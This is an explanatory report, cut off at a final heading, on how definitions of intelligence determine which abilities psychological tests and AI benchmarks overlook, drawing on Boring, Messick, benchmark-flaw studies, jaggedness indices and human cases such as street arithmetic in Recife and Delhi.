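# How the definition of intelligence determines which abilities researchers overlook

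## What is the difference between defining intelligence and measuring it?

In everyday speech, "intelligence" means the mental abilities people use to reason, learn and solve problems. Psychologists have built tests of it for more than a century, and computer scientists now build similar tests for artificial intelligence (AI). Neither field has an agreed definition of intelligence. In a 1986 survey, two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions, according to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024).

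Defining intelligence means saying what the word covers, while measuring it means giving people or machines tasks and turning the results into a number. The two are easy to confuse, partly because nobody can observe intelligence directly. Like anxiety and self-esteem, intelligence is what psychologists call a construct, which Gignac and Szodorai explain as a concept that researchers infer from patterns in thoughts, feelings and actions. Anyone who builds a test of a construct has to decide which behavior counts as evidence of it, and an ability excluded by that decision does not affect the score.

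### From a definition to a number

The British driving test shows the steps from definition to measurement. People may call a driver good for being smooth, patient or quick, or for never having had a crash. Suppose the licensing authority defines a good driver roughly as "a person who can drive alone without endangering anyone." That definition picks out a construct, safe driving ability, which an examiner cannot see, so the authority chooses tasks to test it. The official guide *What happens during the test* lists an eyesight check, vehicle safety questions, general driving, reversing and independent driving, with about 40 minutes at the wheel. The authority then sets a scoring rule. Under *Driving test faults and your result*, candidates pass if they make no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The test produces a score, such as nine minor faults, and a license if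 the candidate passes.

Each step leaves something out. The authority's definition of good driving excludes smoothness for its own sake. A 40-minute test on a dry morning doesn't cover driving on ice or in the dark. The pass mark treats a candidate with 15 small faults the same as one with none.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe much the same chain for AI, using a framework adapted from the social sciences. It runs from a broad concept to an explicit definition, then to the instruments of measurement, and then to the measurements themselves. Separating these steps lets people debate whether the definition captures what they care about separately from whether the test fits the definition. Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for often jumping from the broad concept straight to the instrument, usually a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring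 rule, used to compare systems). Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, for instance, start from different ideas of what it is: problem-solving for MATH, and contributions to mathematical research for FrontierMath. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping had such loose definitions that hired annotators had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. In such cases, someone still chose a definition, but few people could see the choice or object to it.

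### Boring's starting point

Psychologists had this argument a century earlier. During the First World War, the US Army gave recruits test batteries, fixed sets of tasks whose results testers report together or combine into one score. The results caused a public dispute, and the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six essays in 1922, which History Matters describes. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), Lippmann warned that a numerical result makes an intelligence test look like a ruler or a pair of scales, although people have learned to isolate length and weight in any object. In *The Reliability Of Intelligience Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee ordered to devise a one-hour test of athletic capacity that would be valid for all men throughout their careers.

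In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring began with testers' observations that people's scores differ widely, that people cannot change their scores much by trying, and that a second test shows nearly the same differences between them. The tests were evidently measuring something stable. Boring proposed to call this intelligence and, for the time being, to mean nothing more by the word: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

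In context, that sentence is closer to a disclaimer, though readers who know only the sentence may find it arrogant. Boring called the definition narrow and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical term, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. He offered the definition as the only rigorous place to start a discussion of the tests, until further observation allowed researchers to extend it.

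Much of the article concerns what the definition leaves out. Boring held that each task in a battery draws partly on a factor common to all the tasks (which later researchers call the general factor, or *g*) and partly on some special ability, such as skill at arithmetic. Adding up the scores should cancel out the special abilities. Psychologists then tended to forget that these abilities existed, and Boring thought their vocabulary was partly to blame. They reported that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, as if the mind stopped growing then, though skill and knowledge presumably accumulate throughout adult life. He also mentioned competent army surgeons who scored low on the tests but whose value to the army nobody doubted. Boring thought they had less of the common factor and had therefore become competent relatively late, which is possible, but he gave no data on when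 they did.

If intelligence is defined as whatever a test measures, researchers can no longer ask whether the test is any good. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this point about operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on operationalism explains, a procedure that defines the concept is automatically valid, so no evidence could count against it. *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis* (1974) gives a blunter example, in which someone stipulates that a person's intelligence is the number of pounds a scale shows when that person stands on it. The stipulation is perfectly clear, but it tells us nothing about what everyone else means by intelligence.

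A second loss is that, under the narrow definition, the surgeons' skill cannot count as evidence that the test missed part of intelligence, because whatever the test missed is by definition something else. Boring promised to extend the definition, but this leaves no evidence that could prompt him to do so. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe a related complaint, that researchers cannot validate intelligence tests without appealing to intelligence tests.

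Boring's view still has a respectable modern defense. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas and colleagues (2014) suggest treating an IQ score as an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. An index is a weighted total that need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Its makers choose the components for their usefulness, for example in predicting success at school or work. If a society comes to value another skill, testers can add it. This seems a sound case for narrow measures, if users remember that the score is an index. It also goes beyond Boring's slogan, because predictive value is a standard outside the test, which the test can fail to meet.

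### The main families of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They vary widely. Lewis Terman, a leading American tester, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, stressed judgment, practical sense and initiative. F. N. Freeman listed sensory capacity first. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever you want in life, which for some people means becoming a very good basketball player. A tester using Terman's definition would set problems with symbols, while one using Sternberg's would first have to ask each person what they were trying to do.

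Legg and Hutter nonetheless found that most of the definitions describe an agent that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal, and adapts when the goals or surroundings change. The definitions agree only at a high level of abstraction, so a test-builder still has most of the work to do, starting with choosing the goals and the surroundings.

The rest of this report draws mainly on five families of definitions. Several are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, though the exact meaning varies by author.

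- Intelligence is performance on tests. This is Boring's definition, which Van der Maas and colleagues defend in their index version.
- Intelligence is the breadth of an educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and turn the answer into a percentage.
- Intelligence is success at goals across many environments. This is the definition that Legg and Hutter themselves adopted, and they have also given it a mathematical form.
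- Intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The AI researcher François Chollet holds this view, as Gignac and Szodorai report. What counts is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, so skill that took enormous practice earns less credit.
- Intelligence is the ability to do paid work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nils Nilsson's earlier "employment test," which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

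These families of definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The paper checked this claim against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. The educated-adult and skill-learning definitions did not, and the paid-work definition could not settle the question without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the study is best read as a worked example, and the systems have improved since. Still, the disagreement came from what each definition counted as an achievement, and more evidence about the machines would not by itself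 remove it.

Even within one family, researchers have to choose what to include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They start from a standard model of human abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in that model that the machine version drops. F. N. Freeman, who put sensory capacity first on his list, would presumably have kept some of them.

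### Two faults of a test

The standard account of how a test can fall short of a definition comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a test-making organization in the United States. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that a score is one of many possible indicators of a construct, not the construct itself, and that it can go wrong in two ways.

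One fault is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it claims to measure. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct. A science test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of science. A reading test built on a passage that some pupils already know gives those pupils scores that are too high. Messick held that every assessment has both faults, and admitted that people will argue about what is irrelevant. For instance, if the aim is only to predict success in a job that requires reading, the difficult prose may be appropriate.

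Inflated scores are a particular worry for AI systems. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and that an AI's training data may contain material similar to the test questions. A high score could then reflect familiarity with the questions.

The driving test had a gap of the first kind. Grayson and Sexton (2002) report in *The development of hazard perception testing* that learners differ in how quickly they notice a developing danger, and that this skill improves with experience and is related to accident liability. Britain added a separate test of it only in November 2002, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). A case study for REF, the national assessment of university research, associates the new test with an 11% reduction in certain types of road accident. Such case studies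 are meant to show that research was useful, and the reduction may have had other causes, but the figure suggests that the missing skill mattered.

Before 2002 this gap could mislead people in two ways. A learner who was unusually good at spotting danger got no separate credit for it. This is an overlooked ability, something a person, animal or machine can do that the measure in use does not register. Boring's surgeons are another example. A learner who was poor at spotting danger might still pass, which is an unmeasured weakness. Motivation may be another such weakness. In a study of 809 young learners, British transport researchers at TRL tentatively suggested that some drivers have adequate skill but a high risk of accident because of their motivation. People expect too little of someone whose ability is overlooked and trust someone too much when a weakness goes unmeasured, and a single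 test can cause both errors about the same candidate.

Researchers also distinguish competence, what a person or system can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what it does on a given test. The drivers in the TRL study, for example, could drive safely, but the worry was that they would not. Gignac and Szodorai similarly define intelligence as a maximal capacity rather than as typical behavior. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity.

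A poor performance is therefore weak evidence of missing competence unless the test conditions were good. The most obvious explanation for a poor performance is nerves for a learner driver and poor elicitation for an AI system. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and training that testers use to get the system to show what it can do. For example, the same model may fail a long calculation when it has to answer at once but succeed when the testers give it a calculator.

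## How does a definition cause an ability to be overlooked?

Poor conditions during a test can hide an ability, and so can any of six steps taken before or after it. Test-makers choose tasks, discard questions that do not fit, weight and average the results, and sometimes cap them. AI developers then train their systems toward the scores, and readers decide what a low score means. The definition of intelligence shapes most of these steps.

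### Choosing the tasks

The simplest way to overlook an ability is to set no task for it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the Intelligence Index, which the company uses to rank AI models. Version 5.0 combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, mostly in English text. The company also tests image input, speech and other languages, but leaves those results out of the index. If a model learned to follow spoken Swahili, its index score would not change. The company states these limits plainly, and they may not matter to someone choosing a coding assistant, but someone who sees only the ranking cannot tell that "intelligence" here excludes understanding speech.

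*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to choose tasks for measuring jaggedness, an AI system's uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. Testers can start from human mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, from practical skills such as writing and coding, or from records of what people use AI for. A list of mental abilities is easy to explain to users because it has only ten to twenty headings. But Morris and colleagues warn that it may draw attention only to human-like abilities and so hide important skills that people don't have.

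The other two lists are also based on what people do. Catalogs of practical skills, such as the European Commission's ESCO, which has roughly 14,000 entries, describe the work of humans. Usage records contain only the requests that people thought to make.

### Discarding questions that do not fit

Suppose a test has 95 arithmetic questions and five on map-reading. If good map-readers are no better than anyone else at arithmetic, success on the map questions will barely correlate with the total score. A standard quality check would then flag those five questions as possibly faulty.

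Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such checks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If a single total captures everything a test measures about a system's ability, the chance of a correct answer depends only on that ability and the question's difficulty. Stronger systems should do better on every question, so every question should correlate positively with the total. Truong and colleagues took 50 questions that broke this pattern from each of nine benchmarks and sent them to expert reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of these questions. Typical flaws were wrong answer keys and references to missing diagrams.

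Most of the flagged questions on that benchmark were therefore rightly flagged. But the same paper shows mathematically that when a benchmark draws on several abilities, a sound question can correlate negatively with the others. Even in the best case, eight of the 50 flagged questions had no confirmed flaw. Some of those may have measured a different ability, while others may have been flagged because of statistical noise.

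Truong and colleagues leave the final decision to people, but other methods filter questions automatically. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), metabench, a shortened collection of six popular benchmarks, drops questions that are very easy, that nearly all models answer alike, or that correlate weakly with the total score. This may narrow a test less than one would fear. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed the 858 questions in metabench and still found distinct dimensions for quantitative reasoning, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Because it analyzed only the questions that were kept, it cannot show what the discarded ones would have added.

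The definition determines which questions count as faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts a question as bad if, among other things, it draws on skills the test isn't meant to measure. By that rule, the map questions are bad in a test of arithmetic but good in a test of practical intelligence.

### Weighting and averaging

The remaining questions are combined into one score. In the Artificial Analysis index, FrontierCode, which tests changes to open-source software, carries 15% of the weight, so a rise of 40 percentage points on it adds six points to the total. The same rise on GDP.pdf, which tests answers drawn from long documents, adds two. Artificial Analysis chose those weights, but weights can also arise by accident. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a way to combine many benchmarks and acknowledges that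 splitting one of them in two would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

An average score also hides where a system is strong or weak. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) give the example of a biology benchmark dominated by one subfield, which makes a model that knows only that subfield appear broadly competent. They ran 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, grouped the questions that each model handled similarly, and calculated how even each model's accuracy was across its groups. They then removed some questions from the over-represented groups. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, while accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, often shifted by a statistically significant amount.

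Uzunoğlu and colleagues worry mainly about undeserved credit, but a model can also get too little credit. One that was unusually good at botany would gain little on a test with few plant questions. Gaps in difficulty can hide ability too. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can make real progress in a range of difficulty that the questions do not cover while its total score barely changes. This could happen on a benchmark with many easy questions, many very hard ones and few in between.

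Giving every subject equal weight does not remove the problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that users run into a system's large gaps more often than its small ones because large gaps cover more of the work. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, users encounter an average error variance twice as high as an equal-weight benchmark implies. This result is theoretical, and the real figure depends on what people ask the system to do.

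### Capping the scores

Some scores have an upper limit, and the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose is a good place to see what a limit can do. For each task *i*, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by *σ*, the standard deviation of human scores, which describes how widely people differ. They then cap the result at a limit *C*:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

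A value of 2 means that the model scored two standard deviations above the human average. If C is 3, anything higher than 3 counts as 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J is 0 when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it grows as that gap varies more from task to task.

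Morris and colleagues compare two Google models on two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99 on AIME and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has 2.29 and 0.47, which gives J = 0.91. The newer model is better on both tests, and its lower J means its performance is more even across them.

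Suppose we add a third task, such as memorizing a long list of random words in one reading. The older model might do as well as the average person, while the newer one would score 12 standard deviations higher.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Invented task | J with cap at 3 | J without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 12 | 1.07 | 5.06 |

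With the cap, J falls from 1.25 to 1.07, so the newer model looks smoother even though it has gained an ability far outside the human range. Without the cap, J rises to 5.06. This matters because Morris and colleagues suggest tracking J from one model generation to the next, and say that large changes may give early warning of safety concerns.

The cap is useful because it stops a single extreme result from dominating the index. If no human can do a task, the human standard deviation is zero and the model's z-score becomes infinite. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but a z-score of 12 would still count as about 3. Publishing the uncapped scores next to J would preserve the information that the cap removes, with little extra work.

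Many tests also have a ceiling of their own. Using Morris and colleagues' human averages, a perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. No model could reach the cap on either test, because even a perfect score falls below it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. By 2024, four strong models scored within four points of one another on MMLU, and some sites that track benchmarks now exclude it from their scoring.

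### Training and funding what is scored

Scores also influence which systems researchers build next. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how a lab that tops a prominent benchmark wins praise, citations, downloads and public trust, so other labs design systems to compete on the same benchmark. It also reports that some developers are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

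Developers get none of these rewards for an ability that no prominent benchmark covers, so it may receive less money and training data. The system may then really lack the ability, and no score would show this. It is unclear how large this effect is. Branford and Kraft argue from individual cases and a philosophical theory of injustice, and do not measure where research money went.

### Reading a low score as absence

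Even under good test conditions, faulty questions or grading can make a capable system look weak. Truong and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, about 5% of which were invalid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original version and second from the top on a revised one. Strong models get similar scores on GSM8K because it is easy for them, so a few bad questions can reorder the ranking.

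Truong and colleagues also found that the grading software rejected correct answers because of their format. On a problem about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00." Anyone who took those results at face value would have concluded that some very capable models could not do simple arithmetic.

### How common are these gaps in AI testing?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and gave the rest to 29 experts. About 22% of the final papers did not define what their benchmark was meant to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions in the other papers to be contested. Roughly six in ten benchmarks therefore lacked a widely accepted definition of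 what they were meant to measure.

Researchers often chose questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available material, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, which bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that people can handle on paper. A good result does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, a method poorly suited to abilities tested by questions with no single right answer.

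These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed a sample of 46 papers, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The main limit is that the experts judged the benchmarks' design and did not look for abilities the benchmarks had missed. Bean and colleagues therefore show that the conditions for overlooking abilities are widespread, but not that any particular ability was overlooked.

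In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results, and compared how the others ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the answer format was a better predictor of which ones would agree than the concept they were meant to measure.

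BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but models' accuracy rankings on it were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A company can therefore publish a bias score that contains little information about bias. The overlap between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks is harder to interpret, because a strong general ability could raise scores on both, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that.

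In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) searched more directly for missing abilities. They collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025. They had GPT-5.2 sort the benchmarks using an existing scheme that divides mental abilities into those AI systems have largely mastered (such as understanding language), those with partial progress (such as planning) and those AI researchers have rarely explored (such as empathy, lifelong learning and cognitive flexibility). Each benchmark went into the least explored category it touched on.

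Almost all of them fell into the partial-progress category. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires the system to work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which requires it to cooperate with customers. The current Artificial Analysis index uses neither, and its list of retired tests includes the telecom tasks from τ²-bench.

Benchmarks that required even a little cognitive flexibility were counted in the rarely explored category, which makes the shortage more convincing. The classification is less certain. Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times, which tests GPT-5.2's consistency but not its accuracy, and they describe no comparison with human judges. The finding is also partly circular, because few benchmarks are likely to cover a category defined as abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored. The paper still shows, at least, that three companies published very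 little about empathy or lifelong learning when they announced their leading models.

Mineault and colleagues also give an example of a weakness that can be overlooked. They asked three leading models, ten times each, to build a web page with chess puzzles solvable in one move. The models could write a working board with draggable pieces, but none reliably completed the task, most often because the chess positions were invalid. Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to fix this fault.

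### Does what gets measured improve?

Mineault and colleagues claim that AI progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. Progress on well-tested abilities has been fast. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the best MMLU scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 91.8% in late 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair benchmark, the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold a year between October 2024 and July 2026. At that rate, if a system solves half the problems, its successor a year later solves about 85%.

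However, a model's score can rise without its ability improving. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" versions of T5, an older language model, that were deliberately trained on public test material. Some reached strong leaderboard scores without generalizing meaningfully. Measuring an ability also does not guarantee a breakthrough. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used results from an earlier leaderboard to estimate the best accuracy that models could attain. Later models stayed within those limits on every task except hard mathematics, so on the other tasks they may have improved, but no faster than the earlier results had implied.

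Cause and effect could also run the other way. Companies choose which results to publish when they launch a model, and they have an obvious reason to pick benchmarks on which it does well. The abilities they report would then seem to improve quickly even if measuring an ability did nothing to improve it.

The claim that untested abilities stall is much harder to check, because nobody has scores for them. The best evidence that Mineault and colleagues offer comes from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a person would need. The length of tasks that systems complete half the time rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. Over the same period, the tasks that systems complete 80% of the time stayed about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time. A system that completes ten-hour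 tasks half the time therefore reaches 80% only on tasks of about two hours.

Mineault and colleagues put the ratio for people at about 0.04, which means human success declines much more slowly as tasks get longer. They attribute this to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and recover from mistakes. On this reading, the headline number rose sharply while metacognition, which was not tested, hardly changed.

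This reading is plausible but far from certain, because the link to metacognition is a hypothesis. A constant ratio means that the 80% length grew about 240-fold, so the systems became far more reliable on tasks of any given length. The ratio did improve once, from about 0.3 to 0.2, with GPT-4 in 2023. METR did not publish its measure until March 2025.

That date also counts against the strong form of the claim. When METR's researchers tested older models for the 2025 paper, they found that the length of tasks the models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. This ability had been growing for years without a benchmark of its own. Tests of shorter coding tasks probably helped, so the data fit a weaker claim, that training toward a benchmark also improves closely related abilities. But they give no reason to assume that an ability stops improving because nobody measures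 it. People who followed AI through published scores had no figure for this ability until March 2025.

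## What have intelligence tests missed in people?

Untested abilities are easier to study in people than in AI systems. People earn degrees, win prizes and give correct change whether or not a psychologist has tested them, so researchers can compare a test result with what someone does elsewhere. In some of the best-known comparisons, the test-makers had left out an ability because their definition of intelligence or talent did not include it. In others, they meant to measure the ability, but the format of the test kept people from showing it.

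### Terman's missing laureates

The most famous case is one of the weakest. In 1921 Lewis Terman, the psychologist who defined intelligence as abstract thinking, began searching California for gifted children whose careers he could follow. *Recognizing Spatial Intelligence*, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow helped write, gives the cutoff as an IQ of 135, roughly the top 1%. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez took the tests as boys and missed the cutoff, but later won Nobel Prizes in physics. None of the children Terman chose won a Nobel, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*. Nature (2016) gives Shockley's score as 129, but other accounts put both boys in the mid-130s, so they may have missed the cutoff by very little.

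The usual explanation is that Terman's test was highly verbal and had few items on spatial ability, the skill of picturing shapes and rotating them mentally. If so, the test's definition of intelligence excluded that ability. KQED's *Why We Need to Value Spatial Creativity* qualifies this explanation with "perhaps," which seems right. Physicists often do well on spatial tests, but that is weak evidence about two particular boys.

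*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) offers a statistical explanation for why Terman missed the two future laureates. Nobel Prizes are extremely rare, and Terman's cutoff was very high. He selected 1,528 children from about 168,000 candidates, or roughly 1%. Even if a future laureate had been 20 times as likely as the other candidates to get in, each boy would have had only about a one-in-five chance, and Terman would have missed both nearly two times in three. Warne and colleagues simulated the selection and concluded that no practical change to the method would have caught them. They accept that predicting eminence takes more than an IQ score.

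### Spatial ability in talent searches

Large samples provide much better evidence on spatial ability. In 1960 researchers gave a week of tests to about 400,000 American high school students for a survey called Project TALENT, and followed them up until 11 years after graduation. In 2009 Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow used these data to compare the teenage scores of people who later took degrees in different fields. *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* (Lubinski and Kell, 2018) describes the results: those who went into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had been better at spatial tasks than verbal ones, while nearly all the other groups had been better at verbal tasks. *Measuring Spatial Ability for Talent Identification, Educational Assessment, and Support* adds that 45% of people with STEM doctorates had been in the top 4% on spatial ability.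 Humphreys, Lubinski and Yao (1993), in *Utility of Predicting Group Membership and the Role of Spatial Visualization*, had earlier found spatial scores useful for predicting who would become an engineer, a physical scientist or an artist.

Scientists with high spatial scores may also excel at mathematics, so their spatial scores alone don't show that a spatial test is worth adding. Lubinski and Kell report a more direct check on 563 people whom a talent search had identified in childhood. Of these, 160 had published academic work or obtained a patent by age 48. Across the whole group, mathematical and verbal scores at age 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variance in which of these things, if any, each person had done. Spatial scores accounted for another 7.5%. The three tests together left most of the variance unexplained, but the spatial test added a lot to what the other two explained.

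American talent searches, which tested more than 300,000 students a year in the early 2000s, used only mathematical and verbal scores. Webb, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) report in *Spatial Ability* that a search requiring 500 points on either part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, before age 13 would miss more than half of the students in the top 1% in spatial ability. That figure is a calculation from normal curve theory, not a count of actual students.

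Webb and colleagues then studied 1,060 able adolescents, most of whom had not met the usual talent-search standard. In one of the spatial tests, participants saw a drawing of an object and chose which two of four other drawings showed the same object from a different angle. Those with high spatial scores tended to have interests and values suited to scientific careers, and spatial scores helped predict participants' college majors and career plans five years later, though only about half of them answered the follow-up survey.

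The talent searches excluded spatial ability because they defined talent as mathematical or verbal reasoning. Researchers soon recognized the omission. Lloyd Humphreys, who had used spatial tests to classify military personnel in the 1950s, wrote to Julian Stanley, who had pioneered the searches, to suggest doing for spatial ability what Stanley had done for mathematics. According to Lubinski and Kell, Stanley, who had just retired, answered that Humphreys was probably right but that the work would take another career.

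### Arithmetic in the market

Test-makers can also overlook an ability they intend to measure. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) reports a study of four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife in Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, they gave each child a formal test based on the same questions. The children correctly answered 98.2% of the 63 market questions, compared with 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the sums without context on the formal test. The formal test always came second, so practice should have improved their scores on it.

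*Street math and diglossia* (2017) quotes a child who was asked the price of three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each and counted "40, 80, 120." When she had to work out 40 × 3 on paper, she got 70 and explained that she had lowered the zero and then added 4 and 3. She had mixed up the school methods for addition and multiplication, although she could find the answer by counting.

Five children is a small sample, but Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since surveyed 1,436 children who work in Indian markets for *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. Undercover researchers bought odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out each price, add them up (37 rupees), and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Delhi, between 96% and 99% of the children got each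 transaction right by their second try, almost all without help. Only 15% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a standard school test.

The study was large enough to check several simpler explanations. Reading the problems aloud did not help, as only 11% of the Delhi children could then do the division. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference. The children had not simply memorized their prices, because 88% could still work out the cost of their own goods at a new price. Their skill did have limits, as accuracy fell to 61% with two items sold in unfamiliar units.

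Banerjee and colleagues also tested 200 children in Delhi who attended school but did not work in markets. These children did better at written division, with 56% correct, but in a pretend market only about 60% could work out what a customer owed, even with pen and paper and no time limit. The two groups differed in other ways, including that the schoolchildren were on average a grade ahead. Still, the school test did not reveal an ability in the market children and a weakness in the schoolchildren.

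The form of the questions hid the skill here, rather than the definition, because a school arithmetic test is meant to measure arithmetic. Street and school arithmetic need not be completely separate, as Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* describes young candy sellers using street methods on school problems.

### Sorting objects in Liberia

Michael Cole and colleagues found a similar problem among the Kpelle people of Liberia, in work published in 1971. They gave people 20 familiar objects, including foods and tools, and asked them to group the ones that belonged together. The researchers expected one pile for each category. Many adults instead paired objects by use, such as a knife with an orange, because the knife cuts the orange. Psychologists had often treated sorting by use as a less advanced way of thinking.

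Joseph Glick, a member of the team, later reported that people explained that a wise person would sort things this way. When an exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, they made neat piles of food, tools and so on. They could evidently sort by category but thought it was silly. The instructions had not told them which arrangement would earn credit, so the form of the test hid this ability.

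Glick's anecdote shows that a low score on such a task can be misleading, but not how often, because he did not count how many people could produce the second arrangement. Other work with the Kpelle also suggests that such scores can mislead. Carraher and colleagues cite John Gay and Cole's finding that Kpelle traders who had never attended school estimated quantities of rice far better than educated Americans did. Americans' results on their own tests are also hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Consequences of Education*, by Cole and colleagues, notes that age and years of schooling are almost perfectly correlated in the United States. A researcher who tests only American children can therefore easily mistake an effect of school for an effect of growing up.

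### Racetrack betting and herbal medicine

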